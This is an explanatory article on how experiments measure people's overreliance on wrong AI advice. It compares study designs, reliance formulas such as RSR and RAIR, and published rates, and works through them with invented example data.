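# Overreliance Rates in Human-AI Decision-Making Experiments

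## What the experiments do and the terms they use

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong. Since 2019, researchers in human-computer interaction have measured it in experiments. They give people a series of cases to judge, show them an AI's answer to each, and make sure some of the answers are wrong. The overreliance rate is the share of those wrong answers that people accept. Most participants are members of the public who take part online for a few dollars, although the concern behind the research is often about doctors, judges and other professionals.

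In a hypothetical trial, a participant judges whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 in a given year. The screen shows a few facts from a census record: the man is 44, married, and a mechanic with a high-school education who works 50 hours a week. It also shows the AI's prediction, "more than $50,000". The participant would have guessed less, but hesitates, supposes that the AI has seen thousands of these records, and clicks "more". According to the census, the man earned less. The researchers classify this as a wrong-advice trial because the AI was wrong. They score it as overreliance because the participant's final answer matches the AI's wrong answer, and they don't record the hesitation. If the study has 24 such cases, six of them with wrong advice, and the participant follows the AI on three of those six, the participant's overreliance rate is 50%.

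The 18 cases with correct advice are used to measure underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment in which people actually predicted incomes, defines overreliance as the fraction of wrong-advice tasks on which the participant's decision matched the AI's, and underreliance as the fraction of correct-advice tasks on which it differed. The two percentages come from different cases, so a low figure for one is little evidence about the other. Someone who accepts all the advice scores 100% on overreliance and zero on underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives a different formula for overreliance, which counts only correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones.

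### Who takes part, and in what task

A lay participant has no professional training in the task. Researchers usually recruit them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, or on Prolific, a similar site for research studies. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants, and the average study had about 309 participants.

Recruitment for *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was typical. The researchers hired 260 US adults through Mechanical Turk and paid each $2.50 for about 15 minutes, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The researchers then excluded 49 people who had chosen ingredients that were not on the plate in more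 than 55% of the questions, and another 12 who had seen only designs that the paper does not cover, leaving 199. Losses like these are common in online experiments. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) recruited 150 UK residents through Prolific and kept 130, after removing three who failed an attention check and 17 whose answers contradicted the record of what they had done.

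Researchers use lay people mostly for practical reasons. Buçinca and colleagues say that judges and clinicians are hard and expensive to recruit, and that they chose a task about food because ordinary people can reason about it. Many other researchers keep the professional task but give it to crowdworkers, who predict, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend. In their survey of the field, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) caution that nobody knows whether results from crowdworkers carry over to judges or doctors.

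A judge who follows bad advice may jail the wrong person, but a crowdworker in an experiment may only lose part of a bonus, if there is one. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 crowdworker studies from the literature up to November 2023 and argue that money can replace the imagined stakes of the decision as the participant's main motive. In 41 of those studies, the researchers mentioned a base payment but no bonus. When pay is flat, checking the AI's answer takes time but doesn't increase what the participant earns.

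Each task needs a known right answer so that researchers can tell which advice was wrong. Sometimes the answer comes from a record of what later happened, such as whether police rearrested a defendant within two years. In other tasks it comes from human judgement, such as labels people have already given to pictures. Lai and colleagues found that researchers often choose a task because a dataset is available. Predicting recidivism (reoffending) became popular partly because suitable court data were easy to download. They also point out that people may rely more on the AI from the start when they find a task hard, so the measured rate depends partly on the task. Requiring a known right answer also excludes many of the things people now use AI for, such as writing an essay or planning a trip, which often have no single correct result. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied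 reliance in classification tasks, where the participant accepts or rejects a fixed answer.

### An AI that errs on schedule

In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues scripted the suggestions instead of using a real AI, so that they could control the kind and number of mistakes. Simulated AIs are common, and seven of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used one. Researchers also call this method "Wizard of Oz". They can instead train a real model and show participants its output. They can still set the share of wrong advice by choosing cases that they already know the model gets right or wrong.

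In the meal experiment, each participant answered 26 questions in two blocks of 13, with a different screen design in each block. The first question of each block was for practice and did not count. Three of the other 12 came with wrong advice, matching the 75% accuracy the researchers had planned. One participant's overreliance rate for one design therefore rests on three answers and can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. These rates become informative when researchers pool them over many people.

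Researchers choose an error rate of one in four to get enough wrong answers to measure overreliance. If an AI erred once in a thousand cases and each participant answered 26 questions, a study would need about 38 participants for an average of one wrong answer. Researchers therefore plant errors far more often than a good product would make them, and participants who notice a few may become more suspicious than users of that product would.

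Researchers who simulate the AI also decide what its errors look like. In the meal experiment, the scripted AI overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and proposed replacing the one with the second most, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. Someone with a rough idea of what is in food had a fair chance of spotting that mistake. Rough knowledge gives no similar help with the invented mechanic's income. Lai and colleagues accept simulation as a convenient way to set accuracy and types of error, but warn that scripted mistakes may not resemble those of a real model and ask researchers to justify the resemblance.

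Some experiments on AI advice contain no wrong-advice trials. Hussein Keke and colleagues gave participants two well-known brain teasers and access to ChatGPT answers that were always correct. Their study can show whether help improves performance, but it cannot provide an overreliance rate because accepting the advice was never a mistake.

### When the advice appears

The invented trial used concurrent advice, which appears with the case, before the participant answers. With sequential advice, the participant would have seen the mechanic's record alone, recorded a first answer of "less", and then seen the AI's prediction, with the option to change the answer. Changing a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one is called a harmful switch, and researchers can observe it only if they collect a first answer.

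The main attraction of the sequential design is that the researcher can see a person's judgement before and after the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write that this supposedly isolates the advice's effect. They prefer the concurrent design for their own analysis, because in many real jobs nobody makes a separate decision before the system gives its recommendation, and people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. Most of the recent literature uses a sequential design. Raees and Papangelis count 20 papers with a sequential or multi-step procedure and four with a concurrent one, with some papers using both.

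A study's design affects how its numbers should be read. Asking people for their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a step in the interface that makes them think about a case before they can accept the advice. A rate from a sequential study therefore describes people who have already been nudged to think. Buçinca and colleagues tested this step as one of their treatments. Studies with the same label can also differ in procedure. In the "concurrent" group of Hussein Keke and colleagues, ChatGPT's answer appeared only if the participant clicked on one of three ready-made prompts, and people in the "sequential" group could skip the first answer.

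### Where the question came from

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation while disregarding information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the concept first appeared in aviation research and later in work on computer aids for clinicians. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that can follow. A commission error is following an automated aid's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite what that information shows. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the aid didn't warn of it.

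One of the experiments in Skitka's report already has many features of later ones. Eighty undergraduates worked through eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The participants knew that the monitor was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right. The other half did the same work without a monitor, so the researchers could see how many of the six unannounced events people miss anyway.

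Overreliance, as the newer experiments count it, closely resembles the commission error. One difference is that the students could check the monitor against instruments they knew to be accurate, so following a wrong instruction meant neglecting better evidence on the same screen. A crowdworker guessing the mechanic's income has only a hunch to check the AI's answer against. The omission error mostly has no counterpart in the newer experiments, because the AI usually gives an answer on every case. An overreliance rate therefore doesn't measure how often people miss a problem when an alarm fails to sound.

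Human-computer interaction researchers took up the subject around 2019 largely because they hoped explanations would help people catch a model's mistakes. Modern machine-learning models give answers without showing how they reached them. Explainable AI is the effort to attach reasons to those answers, such as the features of a case that weighed most or similar past cases. If the income model's explanation had shown that the mechanic's long hours weighed heavily in its prediction, the participant might have seen that long hours at a modest wage do not make a high income, and overruled it. Buçinca and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most such systems were built on this expectation, which assumes that people will study each explanation and use its content to judge the advice. To test whether explanations helped in this way, researchers needed cases the model got wrong and a count of how often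 people noticed.

### Trust and reliance

Papers in this field often report a trust score alongside an overreliance rate, and the two are easy to confuse. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which in their account trust influences only indirectly: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and people act on their intentions only as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

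People may also rely on an AI they don't trust. A participant who thinks poorly of the AI may accept its answer because the case is baffling or because the pay is the same whether or not the answer is right. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A trust questionnaire therefore can't replace a measure of overreliance. The meal experiment measured the two separately. At the end of each block, participants rated from one to five how much they agreed that they trusted the AI's suggestions. Overreliance was measured by counting how often they followed the AI's advice when it was wrong.

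### Human error probability

Human error probability is the chance that a person fails at a defined task each time the task comes up. In the simplest case, an analyst estimates it by dividing the number of failures by the number of opportunities: three misreadings in 1,000 readings of a gauge give 0.003. Risk analysts use such figures, along with the failure rates of pumps and valves, to calculate how often a plant or an aircraft is likely to suffer an accident. If a control room adds an AI adviser, the analyst also needs to know how often its advice will be wrong and how often the operator will accept wrong advice. Software tests can indicate the first, but a new system has no operating record from which to estimate the second. An overreliance rate also divides failures by opportunities, for what sounds like the same task of rejecting a wrong recommendation. But the people measured are mostly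 crowdworkers judging incomes or meals, and the analyst needs a figure for a trained operator with the authority to run the control room.

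## How an overreliance rate is calculated

An analyst reusing an overreliance rate needs to know which answers the researchers counted and what they divided by. The same 100 trials can give 60%, 43%, 40%, 34% or 24 percentage points, depending on the formula, and researchers have used "overreliance" for the results of more than one of these formulas.

### One set of trials, several rates

Suppose 100 people each judge a case with four possible answers, and the AI's advice is wrong every time. Before they see the advice, 60 people choose the right answer, 30 choose the same wrong answer as the AI, and 10 choose a different wrong answer. After seeing it, 24 of the 60 switch to the AI's answer, and so do 6 of the 10. Nobody else changes their answer. At the end, 60 people have given the AI's wrong answer, 36 have given the right answer, and 4 have given a different wrong answer.

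The overreliance rate is 60%, because 60 of the 100 final answers match the AI's. But half of those 60 people had chosen that answer before they saw the advice. The advice may have reassured them and stopped them from thinking again, or it may have made no difference, and we can't tell which from the data. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that agreement with an AI only approximates reliance, since it includes both people who deferred and people who already thought the same.

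A researcher can exclude those 30 people by counting only the 70 who initially disagreed with the AI. Thirty of the 70 switched to its answer, so acceptance given initial disagreement is 43%. This is a better measure of how persuasive the advice was, but it still includes six people who switched from one wrong answer to another. The rate of harmful switches excludes them by counting only the 60 people whose first answer was correct. Of those, 24 switched to the AI's wrong answer, a rate of 40%.

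Excess error is how much the error rate rises after people receive the advice. Forty of the 100 people were wrong before the advice and 64 were wrong after it, so the excess error is 24 percentage points. The 60% overreliance rate is two and a half times that figure, so using it to measure the harm done by the advice would overstate the harm.

The remaining measures also need trials with correct advice. Suppose the experiment also had 300 of these, which makes the AI 75% accurate. People's first answer is right on 200 and wrong on 100. They then switch to the AI's correct answer on 50 of those 100, and keep their first answer on the other 250 trials.

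Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced two measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. When the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct first answers that people keep. When the advice is correct, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people change to the correct one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates both as counts of trials. For RSR, the denominator counts trials with a correct first answer and wrong advice, and the numerator counts those in which the final answer is also correct.

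| Measure | Formula | Invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | Final answers that match the AI's wrong answer ÷ all wrong-advice trials | 60/100 = 60% |
| Acceptance given initial disagreement | Switches to the AI's wrong answer ÷ wrong-advice trials on which the first answer differed from the AI's | 30/70 = 43% |
| Harmful switches | Correct first answers changed to the AI's wrong answer ÷ correct first answers on wrong-advice trials | 24/60 = 40% |
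| RSR | Correct first answers kept ÷ correct first answers on wrong-advice trials | 36/60 = 60% |
| RAIR | Wrong first answers changed to the correct answer ÷ wrong first answers on correct-advice trials | 50/100 = 50% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all trials | 310/400 = 78% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ all trials on which the first answer differed from the AI's | 80/170 = 47% |
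| Excess error | Error rate with wrong advice − unaided error rate on the same cases | 64% − 40% = 24 points |

RSR and the overreliance rate both equal 60% here by coincidence. A high RSR is desirable, unlike a high overreliance rate. RSR and the rate of harmful switches add up to 100% as long as nobody switches from a correct answer to one the AI didn't suggest.

RSR and RAIR measure reliance more cleanly than the plain rates because they count only the cases where the advice could make an answer worse or better, but this leaves them with fewer answers. A participant who sees three wrong answers from the AI, and gets only one of those cases right beforehand, has an RSR of either 0 or 100%. A participant who gets none of them right has no RSR. When RSR is pooled over a whole experiment, it therefore draws mostly on people who knew the answer and on easy cases.

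The agreement fraction and the switch fraction both count correct and wrong advice together, so neither can show overreliance. The two can also differ widely. In one task in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), where participants took advice from a panel of AIs, the agreement fraction was 94% and the switch fraction 67% when the panel was unanimous. With the most divided panel, they were 67% and 21%. The agreement fractions alone would make participants seem far more compliant than they were.

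### The eight combinations

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. For each combination, this table lists the measures that count it in their numerator.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Measures that count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance rate, harmful switches, acceptance given disagreement, agreement fraction, switch fraction |
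| Right | Wrong | Right | RSR |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance rate, agreement fraction (and, if the first answer was a different mistake, acceptance given disagreement and switch fraction) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | None |
| Wrong | Right | Right | RAIR, agreement fraction, switch fraction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement fraction |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |

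Excess error isn't in the table because it compares two error rates instead of counting a type of trial. In the table, anyone who ends up wrong after wrong advice is assumed to have given the AI's answer. This must be true when there are only two options, but with more options they may have made a different mistake, like the four people in the invented data. A researcher who records only "right" or "wrong" will count them as followers of the AI.

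### Agreement by chance and by shared mistakes

A participant who ignores the AI and answers at random will match its wrong answer half the time when there are two options, and a quarter of the time when there are four. An overreliance rate of 50% is therefore at chance level on a yes-or-no task but twice the chance level on a four-option task.

The number of options also changes how the overreliance rate relates to the error rate. On a two-option task, everyone who is wrong after wrong advice agrees with the AI, so the overreliance rate equals the error rate on trials with wrong advice, and subtracting the unaided error rate gives the excess error. On a four-option task, someone guessing is wrong 75% of the time but matches the AI's wrong answer in only a third of those mistakes.

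Most participants don't guess, so the chance level can be too low a baseline for them. A blurred photograph or a misleading review may lead both the person and the model to the same wrong answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed about 41,000 binary judgements from ten datasets, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous or a video is fake. They compared showing people the AI's advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person breaks any tie. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person chose the AI's answer in 53% of cases without having seen it. Had these people seen the advice and given the same answers, their overreliance rate would have been 53%.

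In the same data, people who answered correctly before seeing the AI's wrong advice kept their answer in 80% of cases and switched to the AI's in 20%. The 20% is much lower than the 53% because it includes only people who had already solved the case. An overreliance rate needs to be compared with how often people choose the AI's wrong answer without seeing its advice. In the invented data, they did so 30% of the time without the advice and twice as often with it.

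### When there is no first answer

With concurrent advice, the researcher has only the final answer. In the invented experiment, the researcher would see that 60 people chose the AI's wrong answer, but not that 24 of them would otherwise have been right, 30 would have chosen it anyway and 6 would have made a different mistake. The researcher can still calculate the overreliance rate and the agreement fraction, but not RSR, RAIR or the rate of harmful switches, because these depend on observing whether people switched answers.

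Researchers can estimate the excess error among people who receive AI advice by having a comparable group judge the same cases without AI. If 40% of the people without advice are wrong and 64% of those with advice are wrong, the excess error is 24 percentage points.

Researchers can also estimate acceptance given disagreement this way. For datasets without first answers, Berger and colleagues defined the potential for change on each case as the share of the no-AI group that disagreed with the AI. They defined the actual change as the difference between the two groups' answers, and divided it by the potential for change. In the invented data, 70% of the no-AI group would disagree with the AI, and advice would raise agreement from 30% to 60%. Dividing that 30-point rise by 70 gives 43%, the same figure as tracking individuals.

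The two figures match only because nobody in the invented data moved away from the AI's answer. A comparison of groups shows only the net change, so if advice had led 30 people from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the number of correct answers would fall by the same 24. The estimate also depends on how researchers handle awkward cases. Berger and colleagues set acceptance to zero when everyone in the no-AI group already agreed with the AI, which pulls the average down. They also set it to zero when people with advice agreed with the AI less often than people without it, which pulls the average up.

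Another option is to have the same people judge the same cases twice. In one of the reanalysed datasets, 21 endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) diagnosed 504 lesions on video without diagnostic advice, then diagnosed them again with advice at least two weeks later. This records a first answer from each person without making them commit to it moments before the advice appears. However, some doctors would presumably change a few diagnoses after two weeks even without AI, and those changes look like responses to the advice.

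### No agreed measure

Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments, chosen from 729 results in a search of two databases for work published since 2018. They excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, but the remaining 22 still don't all use the same measures. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report an overreliance rate, ten report relative AI reliance (RAIR), and nine report relative self-reliance (RSR). Underreliance, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction each appear in eight papers.

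The reviewers sort the papers into three views of appropriate reliance. Ten papers take what the reviewers call the traditional view, in which people should follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought beforehand. Ten take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which covers only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ in correctness. Two take the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 to describe whether the technology sways people for better or worse.

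The three views differ on the 30 people in the invented data who gave the AI's wrong answer from the start. Under the traditional view, they overrelied; under the appropriateness view, they don't count; and under the dominance view, they are a case of "detrimental reliance". Another confusing label is the dominance view's "beneficial over-reliance", which describes someone dropping a wrong answer for the AI's correct one. Under the other two views, that is what the person should do.

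Raees and Papangelis give a formula for overreliance that divides harmful switches by all decisions with initial disagreement, which matches none of the definitions above. On the 100 wrong-advice trials, that gives 24 out of 70, or 34%. The formula doesn't explicitly exclude trials with correct advice, and over all 400 trials it gives 24 out of 170, or 14%. They conclude that the field has not yet settled on its measures. Until it does, averaging "overreliance rates" from different papers makes little sense without first checking the numerator and denominator of each.

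All of these formulas need a discrete answer that is right or wrong. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance a person moves from their first guess towards the AI's figure. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 110 has a weight of advice of 0.25. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to score. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a reply may be partly correct, that a user may accept its argument but reject its conclusion, and that the chatbot's influence can build up over many turns with no single moment of decision. They suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final draft, or whether the user achieved what they set out to do. Neither measure would be comparable with the rates in the table.

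### Good decisions that turn out wrong

Every measure so far judges a decision by its result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that following advice that turns out to be wrong can be the best decision given the information available. Suppose a participant knows that an AI predicts 75% of incomes correctly and that their own guesses are right 60% of the time. If nothing in the records suggests that the AI is wrong, they should follow it every time. They will then follow all of its wrong predictions, one record in four, and researchers will give them an overreliance rate of 100% even though they made the best possible decision each time.

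Guo and colleagues compare people with an imagined rational decision-maker who sees the same information and picks whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, has the better expected payoff. They define reliance as the probability that people choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own, which is calculated the same way as the switch fraction. People overrely if they choose the AI's answer more often than the rational decision-maker would, and underrely if they choose it less often.

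This definition can lead to the opposite conclusion. In the 400 invented trials, people disagreed with the AI 170 times. The AI was right in 100 of those cases, the people were right in 60, and both were wrong in the other 10. If nothing on the screen helps to tell these cases apart, a rational decision-maker sides with the AI all 170 times. The people did so only 80 times, so they underrelied on the AI even though their overreliance rate was 60%. Always following the AI would have raised their accuracy from 71.5% to 75%.

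Guo and colleagues also want to know why people fall short. Someone may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right. Or they may judge that well and still decide badly, for instance because they have misunderstood what a mistake will cost them. The usual definition of appropriate reliance lumps these problems together, although they call for different remedies. The framework divides the shortfall by comparing several scores:

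- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. In the invented data it is 75%.
- The benchmark is the score of the rational decision-maker. If that decision-maker could tell every case apart, it would be 90%, since either the person or the AI was right on 360 of the 400 trials.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score available to someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the participants did but picks the right occasions. Here it is 85%.
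- The participants' own score is 71.5%.

The five points between 90% and 85% are the reliance loss, the accuracy lost by siding with the AI too rarely or too often. The 13.5 points between 85% and 71.5% are the discrimination loss, the accuracy lost by siding with it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, here 15 points, to compare experiments. People tend to show reliance loss if they misjudge the AI's overall accuracy or have a poor rule for when to accept its advice. They show discrimination loss if they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. In this example, telling people how accurate the AI is would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

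Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help, and explanations of the AI's answers did not detectably improve their performance. Bansal and colleagues suggested overreliance as the reason. The reanalysis found that participants sided with the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In another reanalysed experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants looked for fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' opinions, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI.

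The method's weak point is its benchmark, because when every case is different, nobody can be sure how much a perfectly rational person could have known. The 90% above assumes that they could have known everything. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark based on that assumption as an upper bound and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases. They report that their conclusions held under both.

The objection matters less for estimating how often accidents happen, because opening the wrong valve on an AI's advice has the same effect whether or not following the advice was reasonable. It is still a reason not to treat a high overreliance rate as evidence of carelessness. It is also a reason not to make a low rate the goal, since people can lower the rate by ignoring all advice. In the invented data, ignoring the AI would cut the overreliance rate from 60% to 30%, but it would also lower accuracy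 over the 400 trials from 71.5% to 65%.

### Reliance and accuracy can move separately

Schoeffer and colleagues show that accuracy can vary widely at the same level of reliance, and reliance can vary widely at the same accuracy. Suppose an AI gets seven of ten yes-or-no decisions right, and a person follows it on seven of the ten. If they follow the seven correct recommendations and override the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If they follow the three wrong ones and four of the correct ones, only four are right. Accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% with the same AI and the same amount of reliance. Conversely, a person whose final accuracy is 70% could have followed the AI on anywhere from 40% to 100% of decisions.

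Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" more loosely, to mean following the AI more often than it is right. By that standard, the person who accepts all three wrong recommendations and rejects three correct ones doesn't overrely, because they follow the AI 70% of the time and it is right 70% of the time. That person's overreliance rate, as the term is used elsewhere in this field, is 100%.

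For a person who can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, the expected accuracy on yes-or-no decisions is

(share followed × AI accuracy) + (share overridden × AI error rate).

If an AI is 70% accurate on a two-option task, and people follow it 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy is 58% (49% from following correct advice plus 9% from rejecting wrong advice). If they follow it 90% of the time, their accuracy is 66% (63% + 3%). A new screen design that only made people more compliant could therefore raise accuracy by eight percentage points. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would call the design a success, even though the overreliance rate rose from 70% to 90%.

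*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without written explanations. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

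## Rates when the AI's answer is shown with every case

When an AI's answer appears with every case, published rates of following wrong advice run from about 13% to 79%. Part of that spread comes from differences in the formulas used to calculate the rates. Most of the rest comes from differences in the task, the number of possible answers, what researchers told participants about the AI, and how many AIs they showed at once.

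The table below draws on four works. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (University of Deusto, 2026), Vicente and Matute asked people to sort tissue images as positive or negative for an invented disease, with an AI's label above each image. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (LMU Munich, 2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues had people read short biographies and choose each person's occupation from a list of five. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Japanese crowdworkers predicted incomes, reoffending, and whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. The last row is the pooled figure that Berger and colleagues calculated from ten older data sets.

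| Experiment | Participants | Options | AI accuracy | Advice | Measure | Rate with wrong advice | Unaided error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, 2023 (Zhang and colleagues) | 47 volunteers | 5 | 80% | Concurrent | Overreliance rate | About 47% at the start, 60% at the end (single session) | Not measured |
| Tissue, experiment 1, 2026 (Vicente and Matute) | 175 students | 2 | 83% | Concurrent | Overreliance rate | 29% told nothing, 20% told "80% correct", 13% told "20% wrong" | Not measured |
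| Tissue, experiment 2 | 198 on Prolific | 2 | 83% | Concurrent | Overreliance rate | 30% unwarned, 17% warned | Not measured |
| Tissue, experiment 3 | 243 on Prolific | 2 | 83% | Concurrent | Overreliance rate | 35% unwarned, 32% warned | 4% |
| Income, one AI, 2026 (*More Isn't Always Better*) | 30 crowdworkers | 2 | 70% | Sequential | Harmful switches | 51% | About 36% over all cases |
| Reoffending, one AI | 28 crowdworkers | 2 | 70% | Sequential | Harmful switches | 27% | As above |
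| Dating, one AI | 26 crowdworkers | 2 | 70% | Sequential | Harmful switches | 44% | As above |
| Income, three AIs, all agreeing | 30 crowdworkers | 2 | 70% each | Sequential | Harmful switches | 79% | As above |
| Income, three AIs, split two to one | The same 30 | 2 | 70% each | Sequential | Harmful switches | 40% | As above |
| Ten data sets, 2019–2024 (Berger and colleagues) | 1,229 people, 150 of them clinicians | 2 | 77% on average | Mixed | Harmful switches | 20% | Not given as one figure |

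The rates for occupations come from a line that the researchers fitted to their data. For income, reoffending and dating, the harmful-switch rate is 100% minus the average RSR, and the unaided error rate is the share of all first answers that were wrong, including those in cases where the AI was right.

The tissue experiments can be compared with one another because the task and the planted errors were nearly the same. The three single-AI rows can also be compared with one another because they share an interface, a recruitment site and an AI accuracy. The occupation figures don't belong to either group. Chance is 50% on the tissue task but 20% with five options, so the 47% rate, which comes from a five-option task, is 27 percentage points above chance.

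Experiment 3 on tissue is the only row with an unaided error rate for the same cases, so it can be roughly compared with the harmful switches. On those cases, 96 of every 100 answers were right without advice, and 65 were right with wrong advice and no warning. If the wrong advice didn't lead anyone to correct a wrong answer, it turned 31 of the 96 right answers wrong, or 32%. That is within the range of the single-AI rows and above the pooled figure of 20%.

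These percentages are averages, so they don't show how likely a typical participant is to follow a given piece of wrong advice. In experiment 3, the unwarned group's average was 35% with a standard deviation of 39 points, because some participants followed nearly all the wrong labels while others followed hardly any.

### Ten data sets reanalysed

The 20% in the last row is low partly because of the data sets it combines. Four of the ten, with 30% of the judgements, come from dermatologists and endoscopists. In the other six, lay people judged beer reviews, book reviews, hotel reviews, news headlines, deepfake videos and the likelihood of rearrest. The AI's accuracy ranged from 52% on the headlines to 87% on the hotel reviews.

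Berger and colleagues studied what people do when they disagree with the AI. In six data sets, the same people had judged the same cases with and without advice. For each person, the researchers calculated how often they switched to the AI's answer when their unaided answer had differed from it, then averaged over people. The other four data sets had separate groups with and without advice, so the researchers used the group comparison described earlier. They made each calculation separately for correct and incorrect advice and then estimated overall rates with a statistical model.

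People who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was incorrect. They mostly kept their own answers, which was a mistake more often than not, because the AI was right in most disagreements. People disagreed with correct advice in about 21% of all cases and with incorrect advice in about 13%.

The two rates can be separated into a person's ability to tell good advice from bad and a general willingness to take advice. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out signals from noise, supplies the formulas:

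d′ = z(34%) − z(20%) and c = −½ × [z(34%) + z(20%)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43. A person who accepted correct and incorrect advice equally often would have a d′ of zero, so people could tell the two apart, but only slightly. The value of c is about 0.63, and a positive value means a general tendency to reject advice. Berger and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each data set, and both varied widely.

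Comparing accuracy with and without advice gives a smaller estimate of the harm. On cases the AI got wrong, people with advice were right about 5 percentage points less often than people without it. On cases the AI got right, advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points. The 5-point increase in errors is far below the 31 points in the third tissue experiment. One reason is that wrong advice can only add errors where people would otherwise have been right. Nearly everyone could do the tissue task unaided, while many people in the ten data sets would have missed the AI's hard cases even without advice.

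The pooled figures also count some uncertain answers as wrong advice. The headlines data set, the largest of the ten, used fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which answered "unsure" for 65% of the true headlines. The researchers followed the original study in counting "unsure" as incorrect. By the percentages they give, this accounts for about 13 of the 19 headlines counted as AI errors. A reader who called one of those 13 headlines true was credited with rejecting wrong advice, although ChatGPT had only answered "unsure". The same rule applied to "uncertain" diagnoses in the colonoscopy data. Counting these answers as wrong probably makes people look better at resisting wrong advice than they were.

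### Separate answers instead of advice

Berger and colleagues propose replacing AI advice with the procedure they compared it with, a "hybrid confirmation tree" in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person breaks any tie. This would avoid relying on people to tell good advice from bad, which they may barely be able to do.

The researchers simulated this by pairing people who had worked without advice. The tree was more accurate than showing people advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed with it, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people accepted such advice when they saw it.

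A simple model shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 77% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question, the tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.70 × 0.77 = 53.9%.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: 0.70 × 0.23 × 0.70 = 11.3%.
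- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: 0.30 × 0.77 × 0.70 = 16.2%.

The total is 81.3%. With advice, the same people would keep 80% of their correct answers when the AI is wrong and adopt 34% of its correct answers when they are wrong, for a total of 74.6%. The real gain was smaller than this 6.7-point difference, and real mistakes are not independent.

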